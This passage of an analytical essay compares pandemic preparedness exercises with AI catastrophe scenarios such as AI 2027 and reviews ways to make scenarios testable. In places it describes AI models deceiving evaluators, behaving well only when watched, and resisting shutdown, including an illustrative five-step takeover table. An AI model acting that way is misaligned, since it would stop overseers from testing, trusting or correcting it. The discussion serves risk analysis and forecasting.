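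A late reaction can stop only some dangers. A country has to prevent 70 per cent of transmission to bring new infections per case from 2.66 down to 0.8. The same reduction would leave 0.6 for a virus with an R0 of 2, quickly ending the outbreak, but 2.4 for a virus with an R0 of 8, so the epidemic would keep growing. In Martin's AI version, warning signs increase slightly every day for a couple of years, while most people ignore the safety researchers and learn little from smaller disasters. Then attitudes suddenly change and governments restrict AI, either just before the crisis or when it is already too late.

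The main doubt about this version is about incentives. A reader of Martin's post pointed out that people who isolated themselves in March 2020 were also protecting themselves. A company that stops training its best model bears the whole loss, gets a small share of the benefit and may lose its customers to a rival. Private caution therefore cannot do for AI what it did for COVID-19, and governments would have to act, probably together. Another reader doubted that a late ban would last more than several years, because developers would learn to get more from the computing power they still had.

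Martin's evidence is still a good reason to distrust a scenario in which everyone watches a disaster grow and does nothing. It applies less to the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which people see nothing to react to until the end.

### Whether to discount for severity

An official who knew that Event 201's virus was about ten times as deadly as the real one might discount AI catastrophe scenarios as well. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a post that looks back on the whole pandemic, argues more generally that the median outcome is usually what happens, so anyone trying to predict a crisis should mostly ignore the best and worst cases. It also argues that AI safety attracts people who already believe the worst, though it considers the average AI developer far too optimistic.

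A discount treats an invented severity as a measurement that came out too high. The designers of the pandemic exercises wanted to give players hard decisions, so the gap between their viruses and COVID-19 is poor evidence of how well they judged the real risk. Their errors also went in both directions, since the death toll in Crimson Contagion was too low. As the calculation for Modi-SARS showed, one comparatively mild pandemic barely changes the odds of a severe one. It is also unclear what a discount would mean for AI. A virus can easily be a tenth as deadly as planners feared, but an AI that had taken control and wanted people out of its way would have no obvious reason to kill only a tenth of them.

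The rule about medians fails for a different reason, which is that it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which odds are right. A reader answered the post with two sets of odds. The first gives AI a 48 per cent chance of leading to a fairly good world, a 49 per cent chance of leading to a fairly bad one, and a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. The second gives a 97 per cent chance that AI kills everyone or does worse. The median outcome is survival in the first set and extinction in the second. The rule is also a bad guide to how much to prepare. In Madhav and colleagues' pandemic catalogue, a few extreme outbreaks cause most of the deaths, so a planner who ignored them would ignore most of the expected harm.

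It would be fairer to correct for a lean towards disaster in *AI 2027* than in Event 201, because the *AI 2027* writers say they are trying to predict. They may well lean that way, but they gave neither ending a probability, so there is no estimate to lower.

Sceptics have a better objection, that readers mistake a vivid story for a forecast. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thinks it convinces readers more through narrative technique than through forecasting. He mostly approves of stirring people to act, but fears that the alarm may harm the cause of AI safety. The headlines about Clade X and the influence of Britain's influenza scenario both support the objection.

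The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the objection to stated probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that nobody would believe an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years without seeing the evidence. Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) says that sound probabilities come either from a class of similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. They find neither for AI catastrophe, and note that personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

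Forecasters could draw on past pandemics, but published estimates of the odds of another pandemic like that of 1918 still differed widely before 2020. A government that does nothing is implicitly betting that the risk is small, and unreliable odds don't justify that bet.

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the bet where possible by choosing policies that help whichever view is right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. This works less well where the two views call for conflicting policies. They favour wide access to capable models, partly so that defenders can use them, but acknowledge that such access could make a superintelligence harder to control.

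They also offer a rival account of where AI is heading. They call it a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They later admitted, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that the word had misled some readers. They expect AI's effects to be similarly gradual because companies have to turn new methods into products, and people then have to change how they work. Electric power barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

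Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their own scenario their median outcome but say they have not tried to give it a probability, so a reader who discounts *AI 2027* for lacking one should discount theirs too. The two scenarios differ most over research inside AI companies. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt its systems, because it uses them in its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, so faster research does not directly mean faster effects. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the effects may be gradual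 at first but not later.

Events so far fit parts of both accounts, since AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected but has had little visible effect on total output or employment. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor also note that slow adoption has an important exception, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change.

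### What AI scenarios may be missing

*We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* draws a different lesson from COVID-19. Its writer forecast a few narrow measures well but forgot that people would react to them. As a result, the writer predicted too large a difference between countries with and without lockdowns, overlooking that people would stay at home anyway. Such a forecast describes an "incongruent" world in which hospitals are full of dying patients but everyone still goes to restaurants.

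According to the post, people made the same mistake when thinking about AI. Many who worried about AI did not expect something like ChatGPT to make the public take the subject seriously while AI was still fairly weak. They also spent a lot of time on whether a dangerous AI could escape from a sealed computer, but companies connected their systems to the internet for profit. A comment on the post shows that Sotala and Yampolskiy had discussed this commercial pressure in 2015. As with the vaccine disputes in SPARS, someone had foreseen the problem, but few people had noticed.

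The pandemic record only half supports the lesson that scenario designers foresee the threat but misjudge how people will respond, because most designers of coronavirus scenarios also misjudged how deadly the virus would be. The lesson is doubtful for AI too, since forecasters have often underestimated the technology itself. But the responses that pandemic designers missed suggest what to look for in AI scenarios.

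The equivalent of a fast vaccine would be a defence that arrives sooner than the scenario allows. Narayanan and Kapoor give a precedent from computer security. Programs have outperformed people at finding software flaws for years, and attackers could download them freely. But so could defenders, who had better access to the systems they were protecting, and the programs became mainly defensive tools. The wider history of computer security was rougher, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. For loss of control, the equivalent might be a reliable way to detect deception, or AI that does much of the safety research, as Safer-1 might in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

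Such a defence would probably need early investment, as the vaccines did. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments have invested too little in defences against the misuse of AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected. It would also be harder to prove that the defence works, because researchers cannot run a trial that counts AI takeovers the way they counted infections in vaccine trials.

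Politics could surprise scenario writers too. The post on the whole pandemic predicts that AI will become a partisan subject, surrounded by misinformation, as soon as it affects politics. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a 2024 dispute over a California AI safety bill united the bill's opponents, many of whom thought the government was exceeding its authority. In *AI 2027* a committee of ten makes the central decision, which leaves little room for the public to reject a safety measure because the other party supports it. SPARS was wrong about which American party would be keener on vaccination, so writers would do well to try a story both ways, with the parties' positions swapped.

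AI scenarios may also end too soon, as Event 201 did. *AI 2027* depends heavily on one vote in the autumn of 2027. *Hinges and crises* instead considers several crises that might come before any takeover. AI that speeds up science might lead to regulation, AI that is good at persuasion might destabilise politics and set off a war between great powers, and AI that is good at hacking might cause a disaster that the world reacts to. Each crisis would change what governments could do about the next. New models might resemble new variants of a virus, because a safeguard that works on one model could fail on its successor. The post on the whole pandemic expects people to keep using advanced AI even after it has killed millions, because AI, unlike a virus, is also useful.

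### Differences between pandemics and AI

| Difference | Effect on AI scenarios |
|---|---|
| Pandemics have a base rate, and AI has no past catastrophe | Less reliable, above all on probability |
| Scientists understand how viruses spread and kill much better than how advanced AI will behave | Less reliable |
| AI may act strategically | Less reliable, and harder to check |
| Pandemics have long-established institutions, and AI has few | More believable when governments improvise |
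| A few companies control the most advanced AI | Less reliable about decisions |
| AI improves in measurable steps before any catastrophe | More reliable, if writers keep revising |
| Developers read the scenarios | Less reliable as forecasts, perhaps more useful as warnings |

The designers of coronavirus scenarios still made errors, but the base rate of past pandemics and the example of known related viruses limited how far off they were. Informed people disagree about whether the worst plausible outcome of AI is a bad decade or the end of humanity, and there is no past case to narrow that range.

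Designers of pandemic exercises can also use equations from biology that link one number to the next, while *AI 2027* relies on a guess for a key threshold. But AI developers can run a system many times and examine its internals before they release it, whereas nobody could study SARS-CoV-2 before it appeared.

Those tests are less reassuring if the AI behaves well only because it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem. They expect progress in AI to improve both deception and its detection, and they want several layers of defence in case one fails. People who fear superintelligence reply that a capable enough system would pass every test until it had the power to stop pretending. An exercise cannot settle the question, but its organisers can have someone play the AI and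 try to fool the other players. Pandemic exercises did not need this role because a virus does not plan to deceive anyone.

*Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* observes that the world is, in principle, unusually well prepared for pandemics. It already has hospitals, research programmes and bodies that monitor outbreaks. According to the paper, the lessons most likely to carry over to AI concern governance, communication and preparedness, because details such as mask-wearing have little relevance. Governments had to improvise in 2020 despite existing health institutions, so an AI scenario in which they respond smoothly needs more explanation than one in which they don't.

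The small number of developers makes particular decisions harder to foresee. Shumer estimates that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping AI's future. Individual quirks partly cancel out when millions of people decide whether to stay at home, but not when one chief executive makes a decision. But supervising a handful of companies should be easier than changing the habits of a whole population.

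A developer who reads *AI 2027* can add the safeguards that OpenBrain lacked and so make the scenario wrong, whereas no scenario can alter how a virus spreads. Another developer might conclude that a rival is about to win and speed up, which would help make the scenario come true. The American and British record suggests that written warnings seldom change much, but the officials who received them often needed new money or other departments' agreement, and a developer may need neither to change how it trains a model. The closer parallel to such a developer is the South Korean laboratory team that closed a gap in its own tests within weeks.

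## How scenarios can be made testable

A developer or official who wants to act on a scenario needs to be able to tell early enough whether events are following it. Most pandemic and AI scenarios offer little help because they extend years into the future and include no probabilities. Several researchers have proposed remedies since 2020.

### Why detailed stories mislead

Readers of a story without probabilities tend to supply their own. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper on AI and national security, explain why these guesses are often poor. One reason is anchoring, in which people start from the first estimate they meet and never properly reconsider it. Asking for several scenarios only partly helps, because officials often fix on one anyway, as British planners did with influenza. Another reason is availability, in which people judge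 an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, and a vivid scenario can become that example. Frightened people also tend to treat a possible danger as a probable one.

The conjunction fallacy matters most for long scenarios, because each extra event makes a story less likely while the added detail makes it more convincing. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) give the example of people who rate a Chinese-American war that starts in the Taiwan Strait as more likely than one that starts anywhere, for any reason.

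Planning for an extreme scenario can also create dangers. Montgomery and Nelson cite a count in which 90 per cent of the RAND Corporation's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, even though such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

Montgomery and Nelson advise officials to commission varied scenarios, including commonplace ones, from people who know the subject. They also tell writers not to assume technical breakthroughs. This keeps a story plausible, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress so often since 2020 that the rule would probably have made scenarios written that year too conservative.

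### Turning stories into questions

Philip Tetlock led the team that produced the superforecasters. Scoblic and Tetlock want to combine that kind of forecasting with scenario planning. Planners first pick two critical uncertainties and use their extremes to define four possible worlds, as the SPARS writers did. For each world, they identify early events that would suggest it was emerging, and turn these into a varied set of questions. Forecasters estimate probabilities for the questions and revise them as news arrives. If the forecasts all start to favour one world, officials reconsider their strategy, and the planners write new scenarios and questions.

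Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test": someone who could see the future must be able to answer it without asking for clarification. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. Even Scoblic and Tetlock reported a forecast that fails the test, a 68 per cent chance that a COVID-19 vaccine would be widely available by 31 March 2021. By then the United States had given about 150 million doses, but many adults were not yet eligible, so a clairvoyant would have had to ask what "widely available" meant.

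A good question is one whose answer would differ between scenarios. Suppose a planner thinks AI progress is equally likely to accelerate or to continue at its present pace. The question is whether an AI will finish a month-long software project without help by a certain date. The planner gives this a 70 per cent chance if progress accelerates and 20 per cent if it does not, or 45 per cent overall. If the AI succeeds, the probability of acceleration rises from 50 per cent to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.20), or 78 per cent. If it fails, the probability drops to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.80), or 27 per cent.

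The planner can also revise the probability of acceleration before the date arrives. If good forecasters raise their estimate for the project from 45 to 50 per cent, and the planner still accepts the figures of 70 and 20, the probability of acceleration should rise to 60 per cent.

Scoblic and Tetlock's example shows how hard it is to find such questions. RAND had described four possible Chinas in 2050, one of them "Triumphant China". Scoblic and Tetlock suggested two early signs of triumph: China might control the disputed island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020, or its economy might grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023. Neither happened, but both were unlikely in all four futures, so the result does little to show which future is more likely. Forecasters also do little better than chance on events three to five years away. Linking an early sign to a distant future therefore remains a matter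 of judgement. Scoblic and Tetlock also describe no trial in which officials using the method made better decisions.

Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026) develop the idea further in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper by RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus. They break each scenario into the forces behind it and then into observable signals. They keep the questions whose answers would be most useful to a decision-maker, and re-examine the scenario when an answer contradicts one of its main assumptions.

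In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still doesn't know whether a policy would change that probability. They recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different policies. They also want governments to agree in advance on triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research is automated, but Sarma and colleagues expect some to be reluctant to share the figures.

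### Five steps at 70 per cent

Planners can break a single story into steps in the same way. The table does this for an invented AI catastrophe, in which each step has a 70 per cent chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The 70 per cent is illustrative, not an estimate.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| By December 2027, AI does most of the research at a leading company | 70% |
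| By June 2028, the company's AI outperforms its best human researchers | 49% |
| By December 2028, outside testers find that the AI hides its aims | 34% |
| By June 2029, the company lets the AI run its computer systems anyway | 24% |
| By December 2030, staff can no longer shut the AI down | 17% |

A reader who finds every step likely may well think the whole story likely too, but its probability is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent.

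This 16.8 per cent is the chance of this particular story, and the chance that people lose control of an AI by the end of 2030 could be much higher. The story fails if the AI overtakes the researchers in September 2028 instead of June, or if it hides its aims so well that the testers find nothing, but people could still lose control in either case. If the chance of losing control is 20 per cent when any part of the story is wrong, the total chance is 0.168 + 0.832 × 0.20, or about 33 per cent, twice the figure for the story alone. A low probability for a detailed scenario is therefore a reason to doubt the details, but it does not show that the danger is small.

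Multiplying probabilities can also make the story itself look too unlikely. Each figure has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have already happened, and it is easy to forget how different the world would then be. If AI had already overtaken the best researchers, many of today's reasons for doubting the later steps would have proved wrong. If the right figure for each of five steps were 90 per cent, the chance of the whole story would be 59 per cent.

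The story is testable because its steps have dates. If the first step happens on time, the chance of the rest rises to 24 per cent, and after three steps it is 49 per cent. If the first step doesn't happen, readers will know by January 2028 that the story is wrong.

### Asking underwriters to price catastrophes

These methods work only on futures that somebody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. It proposes a routine for thinking up events in the last group and estimating their cost.

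Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. A federal programme gives insurers an invented attack and asks how much they would lose. In one, a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do.
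3. They also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

In the model, catastrophes of type k happen λₖ times a year on average and cost ξₖ each time, so the expected loss per year is the sum of λₖ × ξₖ over all types. Suppose the underwriters consider three events: a cyberattack costing $20 billion with a yearly rate of 5 per cent, a power failure costing $200 billion with a rate of 1 per cent, and an engineered pandemic costing $10 trillion with a rate of 0.1 per cent. These contribute $1 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion, for a total of $13 billion a year. An analyst who had not thought of the pandemic would estimate $3 billion.

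To give a full distribution of losses, each type of event in the model occurs at random at its own rate, and the loss it causes varies each time. Simulating many years would then produce a curve like the ones Madhav and colleagues drew for pandemics.

Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters separate. A writer who has spent weeks on a disaster may come to believe in it, while an underwriter can read the story sceptically and give it a probability close to zero. This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If they are frightened too, one inflated estimate could push the total high enough for a regulator to ban a technology. This risk is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

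The main weakness is that underwriters can rarely check their figures against events. Car insurers can learn from millions of claims, but there are no past claims for an AI takeover. If the rate for the pandemic in the example were really 1 per cent, the expected loss would be $103 billion instead of $13 billion, and it could take decades to discover the mistake. The Atlanta exercise doesn't help with this, because insurers estimate what the attack would cost them, not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues say that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That seems too generous, given what they say about inflated estimates.

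The model also treats catastrophes as independent, although a failure of the power grid could cause a financial crisis. A hostile AI might read the published stories and do something that isn't in them. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret for this reason, but then fewer people could check them. It is also hard to put a meaningful price on human extinction.

### Pandemic exercises after 2020

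The organisers of pandemic exercises have done more to update their plots than to add probabilities. According to Stern, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security helped run an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2022 on developing a vaccine quickly and distributing it fairly. The exercise addressed one of the clearest errors in the earlier scenarios, most of which had ruled out a vaccine for at least a year.

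The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Catastrophic Contagion in Brussels on 23 October 2022. Players had to deal with misinformation and public resistance to health restrictions. Unlike the exercises before COVID-19, this one also considered how governments regard expert advice and included leaders who ignore it. Stern's account of the two exercises does not mention faulty tests or new variants.

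Eric Toner told Stern that some players in Brussels struggled to think beyond the last pandemic. "They kept coming back to, 'Well, in COVID we did this,'" he said. This availability bias could lead to a new version of the British mistake, with planning focused on COVID-19 instead of influenza. Stern points out that the next pandemic might kill a much larger share of patients, mainly affect children, or attack the nervous system.

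Thousands of people took part in Britain's Exercise Pegasus, the country's first pandemic exercise on that scale in nearly a decade, according to Marsh's paper for the board of NHS England, *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*. The exercise took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, and the three days covered emergence, containment and mitigation, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The scenario in the earlier Exercise Cygnus had begun too late in the outbreak to test containment. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase of Pegasus, on recovery, would follow that summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

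The disease was caused by a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The organisers deliberately chose a virus unlike those behind earlier pandemics, although Catastrophic Contagion had also used an enterovirus. Ministers said the lessons would apply to many diseases and modes of transmission, much as officials had once said "ready for flu, ready for anything".

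The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) replaces the influenza strategy of 2011. It commits the four governments of the UK to prepare for five routes of infection: respiratory, oral, by touch, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. It also makes containment an aim. But it still quotes only one worst case, the National Risk Register's unmitigated respiratory pandemic, in which 1.34 million people are hospitalised. It also calls a future pandemic "a certainty" without giving a date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong.

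The UK government has published only early findings from Pegasus and has promised the full report for winter 2026. It plans to give decision-makers access to a broader group of scientific advisers, whereas the Cygnus organisers did not convene SAGE. It will also regularly review and exercise its response plans and issue guidance to local responders, according to a March 2026 summary in Parallel Parliament. The early findings do not show whether the players faced a faulty test, a new variant or a minister who rejected scientific advice.

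### What AI exercises have adopted

Organisers of AI exercises have adopted after-action reports. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers "Day After AGI", a series of games about artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most work as well as people. It reports that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the American government's usual procedures. Other governments and researchers can compare that finding with their own games, which outsiders could not do with Cygnus until 2020.

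It is also common to use several futures, as the Canadian workshop did, but fewer organisers split them into forecasts. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was an early attempt to do so. It described three ways the AI industry and tensions between the United States and China might develop over five years, and chose measurable early signs for each. Agachi and her co-authors have applied their method to the spread of AI agents on desktop computers. The *AI 2027* team grades its story's predictions against events but has not given the two endings probabilities.

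Underwriting has made the least progress. Some companies already sell insurance against AI risks, but Carpenter and colleagues think scenario writing lags well behind, and they say efforts such as *AI 2027* are not yet an established system.

Exercises in which people carry out a task are closer to existing practice, because AI companies already have testers try to make their models cause harm. In a 2024 RAND study, teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The result applies only to models from that time, so researchers would have to repeat the study as models improve.

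Deciding how often to repeat an exercise is harder for AI than for pandemics. Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Sarma and colleagues think even yearly assessments of AI will be too slow if the most powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. If the length of the tasks an AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years.
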